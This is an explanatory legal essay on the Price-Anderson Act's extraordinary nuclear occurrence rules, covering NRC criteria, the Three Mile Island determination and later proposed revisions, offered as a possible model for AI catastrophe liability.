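# Extraordinary nuclear occurrence determinations and waived defenses as a model for AI catastrophe claims

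## What a disaster victim has to prove, and what Congress changed for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, is the United States law on who pays when a nuclear accident injures people or damages their property. A 1966 amendment deals with the worst accidents. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, or the Secretary of Energy formally finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (ENO), the companies that would have to pay lose several defenses that could otherwise defeat the victims' claims. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI disasters, because their victims would face many of the same obstacles in court.

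### What an ordinary injury claim requires

Injury claims in the United States usually rest on tort law, the rules under which one person can sue another for harm. Each state has its own version. The most common claim is negligence, which requires the claimant to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, that the defendant breached it by acting less carefully than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the injury, and that a court can award money for the injury. The claim fails unless the claimant shows that each of these is more likely than not.

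After an industrial accident, breach tends to be the most expensive part of a claim to prove, because the claimant has to find out what the operators did and what a careful operator would have done, and the defendant holds most of the records. For some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, states apply strict liability, which means the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless but still has to prove causation and damage. States differ on which activities count.

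A claimant who proves every element can still lose to a defense. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a claimant whose own carelessness contributed even slightly to the injury gets nothing. Most states now use comparative negligence, which reduces the award in proportion to the claimant's fault, so someone with $100,000 of losses who was 20 percent at fault receives $80,000. Assumption of risk defeats a claimant who knew of a danger and accepted it. A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, often two or three years. Governmental immunity protects public bodies from suits they have not consented to. Charitable immunity, which most states have cut back, once protected nonprofit hospitals and universities. Both immunities matter here because public bodies own some power reactors and universities run research reactors. A defendant can also argue that an unforeseeable event,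 such as sabotage, came between its conduct and the injury and was the real cause.

A nuclear case tried under state law shows how these parts work in practice. In November 1974 Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, found plutonium on or in her body on three successive days. It had also contaminated her apartment and ruined many of her belongings. She died that month in an unrelated car accident, and her father sued on behalf of her estate. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the company conceded that the plutonium came from its plant, which removed much of the usual dispute over causation. The company alleged that Silkwood had taken the plutonium out herself to embarrass her employer, but the jury rejected that claim.

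The evidence of carelessness was mixed. Over about four years the plant had failed to account for 0.522 percent of the plutonium it received, when its regulator allowed 0.5 percent. But the regulator's investigation of the incident found only one violation, a missing record of the dates of two urine samples. The trial judge let the jury decide the case on strict liability but also asked it whether the company had been negligent, in case strict liability was overturned on appeal. The jury found the company negligent and awarded $505,000 for actual losses and $10 million in punitive damages. An appeals court struck out $500,000 of the compensation, holding that Silkwood's injuries belonged under workers' compensation, and all of the punitive damages, holding that federal law governed nuclear safety. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on punitive damages.

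All that litigation concerned one person, and the defendant had admitted where the plutonium came from. A serious reactor accident could produce thousands of claimants in several states, many of them with cancers that appear decades later. The evidence of what went wrong might be inside a wrecked building.

### The Price-Anderson Act of 1957

Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology. When Congress opened the field to private companies, they worried that lawsuits after an accident could bankrupt them. Insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant (Dobbins 2019, *Promise, Peril, and Procedure*), while estimates at the time put the possible losses at ten or a hundred times that. Congress responded with three measures. It required operators to show that they could pay the first $60 million, normally through private insurance. It committed the government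 to covering the next $500 million under an indemnity agreement, a contract in which the government takes on an operator's liability on certain conditions. And it capped the defendants' combined liability for one accident at the sum of the two, $560 million.

The protection extends beyond the plant's owner. Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code, the "persons indemnified" for an accident inside the country include anyone who may be liable for it. They can be the reactor's designer, the suppliers of its parts, or even an unrelated company, such as an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into the plant. Victims therefore don't have to worry whether the company at fault can afford to pay.

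Large power reactors no longer rely on government money, because in 1975 Congress began to replace the federal layer with one that the industry funds. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the combined coverage at $15.5 billion. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe another 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion.

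Owners pay for the second layer only after an accident, in yearly installments that the U.S. Code also limits. At the maximum rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The NRC can ask Congress for money or borrow from the Treasury in the meantime.

The government still indemnifies Department of Energy contractors, as well as licensees whose required insurance is below $560 million, such as operators of research reactors. The indemnity covers contractors for up to $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. A 2024 appropriations act extended the scheme to December 31, 2065. After that date, the government could not sign new indemnity agreements, but existing ones would continue.

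The cap remains, and for a power reactor it equals the size of the fund. If damages exceed it, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, but how much Congress would provide is uncertain. Dobbins cites estimates of nearly $500 billion each for the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Today's fund would cover about 3 percent of a loss that size, so victims could depend on Congress for most of their compensation.

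### Why Congress added a rule in 1966

The 1957 Act made sure money was available to pay claims but did little to help claimants win them. Insurance and indemnity covered only what a defendant legally owed, and state law still determined whether a defendant owed anything. Congress intended this, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both houses, wrote that year that the Act would leave state law alone until damages looked likely to exceed the available funds.

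A claimant's chances therefore depended on where the accident happened. Only a minority of states had adopted a broad rule of strict liability by the mid-1960s, so in many places a victim would probably have had to prove negligence, and the accident might have destroyed the evidence. Deadlines for suing varied too, and a short one could expire before a radiation-induced cancer appeared. Legislators also feared that disputes over state law would tie up many valid claims in court for years, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of Energy Department contractors.

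The Joint Committee considered replacing the state rules with a single "federal tort" for nuclear accidents, but rejected the idea because it expected great opposition to displacing state law. The general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, also saw no reason to change ordinary tort remedies for accidents that resembled the other mishaps of daily life. That argument points toward a threshold, with special rules only for accidents far outside ordinary experience.

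Public Law 89-645 (1966) added a waiver of defenses to contracts that reactor owners already needed. A large reactor cannot operate without a license, and the license requires insurance and, in those years, also required an indemnity agreement with the government. The law allowed the Commission to put into both the insurance policy and the indemnity agreement a promise not to raise certain defenses if an ENO occurs. The promise takes effect only once the Commission finds that an ENO has occurred. Claimants can then enforce it in court even though they never signed the contract.

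The waiver covers fault, the claimant's own conduct, governmental and charitable immunity, and short filing deadlines. In a negligence case, fault is part of what the claimant has to prove rather than a defense, so a defendant who merely promised not to argue about it might still win if the claimant offered no evidence. Congress therefore made the waiver apply even when the waived issue would otherwise be an element of the claim. This gives the defendant's contractual promise nearly the same effect as a strict liability statute. According to a 1985 federal court opinion, *In Re Three Mile Island Litigation*, Congress regarded state law on nuclear accidents as unsettled and wanted strict liability to be the standard in every state.

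The Joint Committee defended this design by reasoning that state law fixes a defendant's rights just as it fixes a victim's, and that the waiver only required defendants to give up some of theirs. That is accurate, but defendants had little choice, because a utility that refused the clause could not run a large power reactor. The technique worked because every important defendant already needed a federal license or contract, and the government could write the waiver into it. Anyone who wants to copy the technique for another industry has to find an equivalent document or another way to bind defendants.

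The same law let insurers and the Commission pay victims immediate assistance after any nuclear accident without asking them to sign away their claims. It also gave a federal district court jurisdiction over lawsuits arising from an ENO, and in 1988 Congress extended that jurisdiction to smaller accidents.

### An extraordinary occurrence and an ordinary incident

The Act defines a "nuclear incident" as any occurrence in the United States in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury, illness, death, or the loss of property or its use. The definition has no minimum size, so a leak that makes one neighbor ill qualifies without any official declaration. The insurance, the indemnity and the cap apply to any nuclear incident.

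A nuclear incident is an ENO if the NRC or the Secretary of Energy determines that it meets two tests. The release test requires that the incident dispersed nuclear material from its intended place of confinement, or produced radiation, at substantial levels offsite. The damage test requires that it "has resulted or will probably result in substantial damages" to people or property offsite. The word "probably" lets the agency act on a forecast, before the full harm has appeared, which could matter a good deal when the harm is cancer.

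Congress did not define "substantial" but instructed the agency to publish written criteria. The NRC's criteria set numerical thresholds for radiation doses, contamination, injuries and financial loss. Under the U.S. Code, no court or other official may review a determination that an ENO has or has not occurred, so a utility cannot appeal a finding against it, and victims cannot appeal a refusal to declare an ENO.

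The NRC has never declared an accident an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO). By Brown's account, it had ruled on only one, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance still paid claims, because a nuclear incident is enough to trigger payment, but the claimants' rights continued to depend on state law. The Joint Committee had explained in 1966 that without an ENO finding, victims would keep whatever rights their state's law gave them, which might include strict liability.

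When the NRC or the Secretary finds an ENO, a claimant no longer has to prove that anyone was careless, and the defendants cannot rely on the defenses they have waived. The claimant still has to prove that the accident caused the injury, as well as the amount of the loss.

People harmed by a large AI failure would have to prove similar things, under laws that also vary by state. They would have to show what a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, did wrong inside systems that outsiders cannot easily inspect. The developer could answer that a customer or a criminal was the real cause. Suppose Congress gave a public body, a declaring authority, the power to find that a harmful AI event met a legal definition, with effects like those of an ENO. Could such a declared AI event help its victims in the same way, and how would Congress have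 to write the rule?

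## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides that an accident was extraordinary

Congress left it to the agency to decide what counts as "substantial". The Atomic Energy Commission set the criteria in October 1968, and the NRC, which inherited its rules, still uses them. They are in five short sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 140.81 to 140.85, which apply to reactors and other nuclear facilities that the NRC licenses. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, gives the text as it stood in August 2026.

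### Who can start the process, and how long it takes

The Commission can consider on its own initiative whether an accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO). If it doesn't, three groups can petition for a ruling: anyone the accident affected, the licensee or another party to an indemnity agreement, and companies that provide the required insurance. Petitioners request a ruling on whether or not the accident was an ENO, so an insurer that wants a quick finding that it wasn't can also petition.

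If the Commission lacks the information to declare an ENO within 7 days of learning of an event, or does not expect to have it by then, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice includes the date and place of the event and a request for information from the public. Meanwhile, senior agency staff collect evidence and write a report on which the Commissioners can base their decision. The rule does not provide for a hearing or give petitioners a right to respond to the staff report.

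The Commission has 90 days after publishing the notice to declare an ENO. If it does not, the event does not count as one. The Commission can extend the deadline by publishing another notice, and the rule limits neither the length nor the number of extensions.

This default matters because working out what doses thousands of people received can easily take longer than three months. If the agency hasn't decided by then and doesn't publish an extension, the result is the same as if it had studied the accident and decided against the victims.

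### The release test

The release test (Criterion I) first requires that radioactive material escaped from its intended place of confinement or that radiation reached places offsite. "Offsite" means outside the location described in the plant's indemnity agreement, so even severe contamination that stays inside the plant does not count. Related happenings count as one event, so three leaks in the same breakdown count as one release.

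The Commission must then find either a large enough dose or enough contaminated ground. The dose thresholds are in rems, a unit that measures radiation by its biological effect. A projected dose above any one of these levels is enough:

- 20 rems to the whole body
- 20 rems to the bone marrow
- 30 rems to the thyroid
- 60 rems to the skin
- 30 rems to any other organ or tissue

The radiation limits that the NRC adopted in 1991 require a licensee to keep a member of the public's dose under 0.1 rem a year, so 20 rems is 200 times the annual limit. The 20 rems includes both radiation from outside the body and whatever a person might take in from air, water, food or the ground.

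The Commission can count people who "were, could have been, or might be exposed", even if nobody received the dose, and one person is enough. Without this wording, evacuees could lose their easier route to compensation because a successful evacuation kept their actual doses low.

The contamination thresholds depend on the type of radiation and who owns the contaminated land. For a release from a plant, the contaminated area must total at least 100 square meters (less than half a tennis court).

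| Source of the radiation | Land next to the site that the operator owns or leases | Other offsite land |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha particles from elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium | 3.5 microcuries per square meter | 0.35 microcuries per square meter |
| Other alpha particles | 35 microcuries per square meter | 3.5 microcuries per square meter |
| Beta or gamma radiation | 40 millirads per hour | 4 millirads per hour |

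Microcuries measure the amount of radioactive material, and millirads per hour measure how fast a surface gives off a dose, here at one centimeter. The readings exclude natural background radiation and refer to levels at least eight hours after the material landed, when the shortest-lived substances have largely decayed. The threshold for a neighbor's land is a tenth of the threshold for the operator's own adjoining land. A spill during transport has no minimum area, and the stricter levels in the right-hand column apply wherever it happens.

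### Why the numbers are not a measure of harm

The Atomic Energy Commission wrote into the regulation that its dose levels, including 20 rems, do not mark the point at which damage will occur or is likely to occur, or the point at which people should take protective action. The levels also do not imply that any safe threshold of exposure exists.

The Commission set separate thresholds for the release test because its existing safety limits included a large margin of safety, so a plant could exceed one without any prospect of substantial injury. Under those limits, ordinary violations would have met the test. The Commission therefore chose levels clearly above anything normal operations would produce, and described them as values for administering the 1966 law.

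Because of the disclaimer, the regulation doesn't support either side's claims in court about whether a dose was harmful. Suppose the NRC has declared an ENO and a resident with thyroid cancer received 12 rems to the thyroid. The defendants can still contest causation, and without the disclaimer they could argue that the government considers a thyroid dose dangerous only at 30 rems or more. A resident who received 35 rems could argue that the NRC had already found the dose harmful.

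### The damage test

Once an accident has met the release test, the Commission applies the damage test (Criterion II), which can be met in any of four ways. Three of them depend on dollar thresholds that have not changed since 1968. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index averaged 34.8 in 1968 and 313.7 in 2024, so prices rose about ninefold, and they have risen further since. The right-hand column shows what the thresholds would be if they had kept pace with inflation.

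| Route | Threshold in the regulation | Equivalent in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Five or more people offsite die or go to the hospital within 30 days | Not applicable |
| Single loss | One person loses $2.5 million | About $22.5 million |
| Total loss | All losses together reach $5 million | About $45 million |
| Widespread loss | At least 50 people lose $5,000 each, and losses total $1 million | About $45,000 each and $9 million in total |

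Under the widespread-loss route, 50 people who lose exactly $5,000 each have lost $250,000 in total, only a quarter of the $1 million the rule requires. Fifty people would reach that total if they lost $20,000 each on average, as would 200 people who lost $5,000 each.

The injury route covers only fast, visible harm. The five people must show "objective clinical evidence of physical injury" from the hazardous properties of the nuclear material. This excludes people hospitalized overnight only for observation and people who break a leg in a car crash during the evacuation. Plant workers hurt onsite are also excluded.

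Cancer has little role in the damage test. The Act's wording would allow a forecast of future cancers, but the regulation applies forecasts only to the routes based on financial loss. It bases that loss on four things: the cost of making property usable again, the loss of its use, its value if nobody can restore it, and the cost of appropriate steps to avoid exposure. Medical bills and lost wages from illness don't count. An accident that would cause several hundred cancers over thirty years would therefore have to qualify through property damage or evacuation costs. A release that large would probably cause plenty of both, but a claimant with cancer would then have an easier lawsuit only because of the neighbors' property losses.

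Inflation has made the financial thresholds much easier to meet. A $5,000 loss in 2024 is equivalent to a loss of about $555 in 1968. The NRC does update other amounts in the same part of the regulations, including the maximum that an owner can owe after an accident, which is now $158,026,000 per reactor, according to eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*. The Act requires the agency to adjust that maximum for inflation at least every five years, but doesn't require it to adjust the damage thresholds.

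### Why an accident must meet both tests

The release test establishes that something exceptional happened at the plant, and the damage test establishes that people outside it suffered enough to justify changing the rules of the lawsuit. A large release over an empty stretch of ocean could meet the release test, but waiving defenses would serve no purpose because nobody would have a claim.

The opposite case is an accident with heavy losses but little release. In 1968, the Atomic Energy Commission said in the regulation that it had set the release levels so low that an accident was extremely unlikely to meet the damage test without exceeding them. Inflation has weakened that reasoning. If officials evacuate 10,000 people as a precaution and each spends $500 on hotels and travel, the total is $5 million, which meets the total-loss threshold. The Commission could count those costs because protective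 measures are on the list of losses, even if almost no radioactive material escaped. To have the same value as in 1968, the threshold would have to be $45 million, or $4,500 for each evacuee. In an accident like this one, the release test is now mainly what keeps ordinary state law in place.

### An invented accident

Suppose that on March 1 a filter fails at a power reactor and radioactive iodine drifts over a farming valley. The NRC learns of it the same day. By March 8 it has only scattered measurements, so on March 9 it publishes a notice. Unless it extends the time, it has until June 7 to declare an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

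Iodine settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and people who drink the milk absorb the iodine in their thyroid glands. For a child at the nearest farm, staff project 4 rems to the thyroid from radiation outside the body, 9 from breathing the air and 21 from milk. The total is 34 rems, above the threshold of 30. The farm has poured its milk away, but the child could have drunk it, so the Commission can still count that dose. Radiation from the ground is 3 millirads per hour, below the 4 that would qualify, but the accident meets the release test on the projected dose alone.

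The damage is modest, and nobody is hospitalized. A dairy company loses $1.4 million in milk and unusable pasture. Sixty homeowners lose $18,000 each, a total of $1.08 million, because they have to move out while crews clean their properties.

| Route | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | No deaths or hospital stays | No |
| Single loss | Largest loss is $1.4 million | No |
| Total loss | $2.48 million | No |
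| Widespread loss | 61 losses of at least $5,000, totaling $2.48 million | Yes |

The dairy counts toward the 61 because the Act defines "person" to include companies. One route is enough, so the Commission declares an ENO. The dairy and all sixty homeowners can now sue without proving that the operator was careless about the filter.

If the wind shifts slightly, the iodine reaches 45 homes instead of 60. Total losses fall only 11 percent, to $2.21 million, but 46 people have now lost $5,000 or more, and the rule requires 50. The accident comes no closer to qualifying by any other route. It is therefore not an ENO, and the 45 households, with the same losses as before, have to rely on their state's law, which may require them to prove negligence.

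The accident can also fail at the first stage, the release test. With sixty homes again, but with the milk adding only 15 rems to the child's dose, the total is 28 rems. That is below the threshold, and the ground readings are too low to make up for it, so the $2.48 million of damage makes no difference.

Even the original version qualifies only because the thresholds have not risen with inflation. The $5,000 threshold would otherwise be about $45,000, and a loss of $18,000 would not meet it.

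### No appeal

The households that missed out by four claimants could not challenge the result. The Act's definition of an ENO, section 2014(j) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, has barred review since the 1966 amendment. Under the text in *Definitions* on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law, the agency's determination is final whichever way it goes, and neither the courts nor anyone else in government can review it. The clause also barred review of the NRC's finding that the Three Mile Island accident was not an ENO, a finding that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, mentioned in later litigation.

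The wording leaves some room for argument because it protects a "determination", and the Commission arguably makes none when it lets the 90 days run out. A claimant could say that a court may at least examine the outcome in that case. The NRC could reply that its regulation treats silence as a decision. The clause also doesn't mention the written criteria, so a lawsuit against the regulation itself would raise a different question from one against a single finding.

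### The Energy Department's version

The Secretary of Energy makes the finding for accidents involving the department's own contractors, such as the companies that run nuclear weapons sites. The department's rule, 10 CFR Part 840, dates from 1984, according to CustomsMobile's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, and its five sections match the NRC's. An accident must meet both criteria, and it is not an ENO if the Secretary makes no finding within 90 days of a notice, according to FindLaw's *Determination of extraordinary nuclear occurrence*. The damage test begins with the same injury threshold and $2.5 million loss threshold as the NRC's, according to CustomsMobile's *Criterion II*.

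In 2026 the Department of Energy came close to putting an expiry date on this rule, Part 840. A presidential order of April 2025 had told several energy agencies to make their regulations lapse unless the agencies renewed them. On May 29, 2026, the Department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) listed Part 840 among the rules that would expire one year after July 13, 2026. The Department had used a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes, which requires it to withdraw a change that draws significant objections. It received such objections and withdrew the expiry rule on July 9. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports one commenter's objection that rules could expire automatically even if the Department never held the comment periods it had promised. An identical proposal, published the same day as the expiry rule, was still pending in July.

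The Department's reasons for its choices are hard to reconcile with the Act. It said that it had spared the nuclear safety rules that support contractors' indemnity because Price-Anderson depends on them, and that it had left out regulations that Congress required. But Congress also required the Secretary to put the ENO criteria in writing. The Department could answer that the Act does not require the written criteria to be a regulation, and publish them some other way. If Part 840 lapsed and nothing replaced it, the Secretary could still declare an ENO, but victims of an accident at a weapons site would have no published numerical criteria to cite, no stated right to petition, and no deadline for an answer.

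### What has changed at the NRC

The NRC has been rewriting its regulations quickly since May 2025, when a second presidential order called for a wholesale revision. Several of the new rules affect Part 140, which contains the ENO criteria, but none changes either test.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2025), published in December 2025, amended Part 140 among other parts of the agency's regulations. All but one of its provisions took effect on January 8, 2026, according to the agency's confirmation notice. In Part 140, it set an expiry date of January 8, 2027 for a section on who may issue official interpretations, but set none for the five sections on extraordinary nuclear occurrences (ENOs). A rule of March 30, 2026 then extended the ENO provisions to holders of licenses under Part 53, a new set of licensing requirements.

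Two more changes were at the proposal stage in mid-2026. In April the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) listed 14 planned revisions, two of which involved Part 140. One, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 1, would extend the ENO provisions to very small reactors licensed under another new part. The other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, would add insurance requirements for plants that reprocess spent fuel.

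The same list includes a plan to revise the NRC's basic radiation protection standards. Even if that plan loosened the ordinary dose limits, the release test would stay at 20 rems to the whole body, because the Atomic Energy Commission deliberately kept the two sets of numbers separate in 1968.

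## The Three Mile Island determination, and the attempt to change the test

The NRC has applied its criteria for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) to one accident. On March 28, 1979, equipment failures, design flaws and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The accident wrecked the reactor but released very little radioactive material beyond the site. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many other residents left on their own. Residents soon sued, and if the NRC declared an ENO, they would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

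### Thirteen months to an answer

Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff took up the question within a week of the accident. The Black Vault, an online archive of government records, lists a 17-page staff paper on the subject, dated April 2, 1979, on its page *Possible Determination of an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence*. The formal process was much slower, as the dates in the NRC's *Determination* (1980) show.

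| Date | Step | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|
| April 2, 1979 | Date of the first staff paper | 5 |
| April 4 | End of the 7 days in the rule | 7 |
| July 2 | Staff recommend a formal proceeding | 96 |
| July 23 | Commission publishes its notice | 117 |
| October 21 | End of the 90 days after the notice | 207 |
| November 21 | Public hearing in Harrisburg | 238 |
| December 31 | Staff panel submits its report | 278 |
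| April 16, 1980 | Commission finds that the accident was not an ENO | 385 |

The rule requires a notice after 7 days. The NRC's notice of July 1979 was 110 days late if the period began with the accident, but on time if it began on July 20, when the Commission announced that it would consider whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Nobody had petitioned yet, but the Commission gave two reasons for going ahead. The accident was the most serious so far at a licensed plant, and the question was likely to come up in the lawsuits, where the Commission wanted to help the court.

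The 90-day deadline passed a month before the hearing, and the Commission's own history of the case doesn't mention an extension. Making no determination has the same effect as a negative finding, so a missed deadline could hurt only the residents.

Much of the time went to public participation that the rule doesn't require. In August the Commission set up a panel of senior staff, chaired by the agency's Executive Director for Operations. Lawyers for the residents in the class actions asked for a public hearing, and the Commission held one at which seven people spoke. The agency also received 58 written comments on the general question and four on the panel's report. Only the comment from the residents' lawyers examined the report in detail.

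The panel concluded that the accident did not meet the release test and that there was too little information to say whether it met the damage test. It did not evaluate the criteria themselves because the Commission planned to do so separately, according to the notice that Saltzman (1980), the head of the NRC's indemnity group, sent to a congressman who had commented.

The Commissioners checked whether the panel's assumptions were cautious enough, whether it had overlooked any data, and whether the record showed errors serious enough to need a new analysis. They then accepted its findings without redoing its calculations.

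### Measuring the release

Before comparing doses with the criteria, the panel had to decide where the site ended and when the accident ended. In its report, published by the NRC as NUREG-0637, the panel treated everything outside the permanent fence on the island as offsite, including land the utility owned. The possible boundaries were less than 100 feet apart at the points nearest the plant, and this one was the most favorable to the residents.

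The panel treated the accident as lasting 43 days, from March 28 through May 9, when discharges had fallen back within the ordinary limits. Any later release above those limits would be a separate nuclear incident. The residents' lawyers wanted the Commission to delay a negative finding until no more releases were possible. The Commission refused because cleaning up the reactor might take several more years and Congress wanted a quick answer.

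The criteria also count doses that people "could have been" exposed to, so the panel calculated doses for hypothetical people. One was at the places with the highest recorded doses, where nobody is known to have been. Another stayed outdoors just beyond the boundary throughout the releases, at the spots where the panel thought exposure was highest. To get an upper limit, the panel also imagined someone who always knew where the radiation was strongest and could move there immediately.

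It made further assumptions that raised the dose estimates. It added a margin for measurement error large enough to give 99.9 percent confidence, and it did not correct the readings from the dosimeters, the devices that recorded the doses, even though tests showed that they overstated this type of radiation by a factor of 1.2 to 2.2.

The panel did the calculation twice, once from an estimate of how much material had escaped from the reactor and once from readings taken around the plant. The table shows how far the upper limits fell below the thresholds in the release test.

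| | From the estimated release | From measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to a person | About 4 to 25 times below | 6.6 times below (skin) to 14 times below (whole body) |
| Contaminated ground | About 6 times below (beta radiation) to several hundred times below (gamma radiation) | About 100 to 1,000 times below |

The upper limit on the dose, based on measurements, was about 1.4 rems for the whole body, against a threshold of 20, and about 9 rems for the skin, against a threshold of 60. Some of the dose totals based on the estimated release would have required a person to be in two places at once. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than the 0.1 rem a year the NRC now allows for a member of the public.

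The numbers were far enough apart that the panel's assumptions didn't decide the outcome. Because measurements of offsite radiation always involve error, the Commission regarded the thresholds as a guide to what "substantial" means. In a closer case, it would consider the release test met if a reasonable scenario or a good measurement put a person's dose in the "tens of rems". On that reading, the milder version of the invented iodine leak in the previous section, with a projected thyroid dose of 28 rems against a threshold of 30, might qualify after all.

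### The child downwind

The residents' lawyers argued that a child at the site boundary who moved to stay downwind of the plant for all 43 days would have received a thyroid dose that met the threshold. The panel had refused to calculate this dose because it found it "inconceivable" that an infant had been anywhere near the boundary, and unrealistic to assume that anyone had stayed downwind for six weeks.

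The Commission sided with the panel. It was willing to use an extreme calculation to show that the accident fell short, because if even a hypothetical person with impossibly high exposure received too little radiation, no real person could have received enough. But it would not declare an ENO on the basis of such a calculation.

That rule is sensible, because otherwise almost any release could qualify if someone imagined an unlucky enough victim. But the panel didn't apply it consistently. It calculated a dose for a person who could sense radiation and travel to it, but wouldn't consider an infant near the fence. The Commission itself thought the first case went beyond any fair reading of "could have been" exposed. The regulation doesn't specify how plausible a hypothetical exposure has to be, so the Commission had to set that standard during the case.

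The lawyers also cited a study by researchers in Heidelberg, Germany, that estimated much higher doses from living near nuclear plants. NRC staff said its estimates were 10 to 10,000 times too high compared with NRC values or measurements near American reactors. The study also concerned radiation in food, whereas the main exposures at Three Mile Island came from radiation outside the body and from inhaled iodine. Two Commissioners thought the study was irrelevant.

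### Why nobody ruled on the damage

The Commission made no finding on the damage test. An accident has to meet both tests to be an ENO, and this one had already failed the release test. The Commission also said the circumstances of the accident made a finding on damage "almost impossible to reach".

Most of the harm people claimed didn't come from radiation. Insurers had already paid for most of the losses directly tied to the evacuation. The remaining lawsuits sought compensation for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the Commission thought that only long litigation could establish the value of these losses. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release. The law's drafters seem to have pictured a sudden release that contaminated people and land, after which officials could quickly estimate the losses. At Three Mile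 Island the releases went on for weeks and caused mostly anxiety and some evacuation.

The NRC now conceded that an accident could meet the damage test without meeting the release test, a possibility the Atomic Energy Commission had thought extremely unlikely in 1968. The NRC could imagine an accident that did even more damage inside a plant and caused a widespread and costly evacuation, but had only minor radiological consequences.

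In July 1979 the Commission's staff thought that evacuation losses might reach the $5 million in the damage test, depending on how broadly the categories were read, but that the insurers' voluntary payments probably wouldn't. By 2000 more than $70 million had been paid in damages and expenses, mostly for evacuation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). Even if "mostly" means just over half, evacuation costs alone were about seven times the threshold.

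Even so, a finding on damage would have involved a real dispute, because the regulation counts the cost of protective steps only if they were "appropriate" to reduce or avoid exposure. That clearly covers a pregnant woman who lived three miles away and followed the governor's advice. It is less clear whether it covers a family twelve miles away that decided to leave, and the Commission never said whose costs it would have counted.

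The Commission acknowledged that "in ordinary parlance" the accident was extraordinary, because it had badly damaged the reactor, driven people from their homes and worried the whole country. It said its decision only applied a legal definition, and that the accident had shown the definition's criteria needed to be reexamined. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky went further and called the criteria outdated and too lax about radiation.

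Because of the negative finding, the federal court in Harrisburg would apply state law without any waiver of defenses. This made little difference to evacuees, because insurers had already compensated most of them. It mattered to people with disputed claims. A shop owner who said the accident had ruined the business, for example, might now have to prove negligence as well as causation.

### The 1979 petition and the three options

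In July 1979 Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, petitioned the NRC through its litigation group and its Critical Mass Energy Project on behalf of five people from Middletown, a town near the plant. It asked the NRC to declare the accident an ENO, and to change the criteria whether or not it made that declaration. It argued that Congress had only wanted to separate serious accidents from events in which nothing unusual happened, so accidents much smaller than this one could qualify. The NRC treated the request for a declaration as a comment on the proceeding it had just opened, and the request for new criteria as a petition to change its rules.

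The only person who commented on the proposed change was a utility official, who said that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and could eventually make coverage hard to get. The Commission later answered that insurers had told Congress in 1966 that premiums would depend mainly on their experience with claims, and that they did not expect the waivers to have any effect.

On April 9, 1985, almost six years after the petition, the Commission proposed three replacements for the test (enclosed in Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000). It had three complaints about the existing criteria. The dose thresholds no longer matched newer federal guidance on when to protect the public in an emergency. Clinical evidence of radiation injury was unreliable because stress can cause some of the same symptoms. Financial losses had been hard to add up quickly.

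James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, two of the Commissioners, were behind Option 2 and Option 3 respectively.

| | Existing test | Option 1 | Option 2 (Asselstine) | Option 3 (Bernthal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 rems to the whole body | 5 rems to the whole body | 5 rems to the whole body | 10 rads in the air over 24 hours, or ground giving off 10 millirads per hour |
| Who has to be exposed | Anyone who was, could have been or might be | Someone who was or probably will be | A real or imagined person at the site boundary throughout | Nobody |
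| Injury | Five people dead or in the hospital | Five people with doses above 100 rads | 100,000 person-rems within 50 miles | No separate test |
| Financial loss | Estimated losses in dollars | Taxable property, jobs and evacuees | Taxable property, jobs and evacuees | No separate test |

A rad measures how much radiation energy something absorbs, and for gamma radiation one rad roughly equals one rem. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, so a tenth of a rem received by each of a million people is 100,000 person-rems. Asselstine wanted a collective measure because a serious accident could cause far more harm through later cancers, which the existing test leaves largely uncounted, than through immediate illness.

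Options 1 and 2 kept the two-part structure but replaced estimates of financial loss with things officials could count soon after an accident: the assessed value of property that needed decontamination, the number of people out of work, and the number who had evacuated. The Commission set each threshold at the equivalent of about $2.5 million in losses. For lost work it assumed $100 per person per day, so the threshold was 25,000 person-days.

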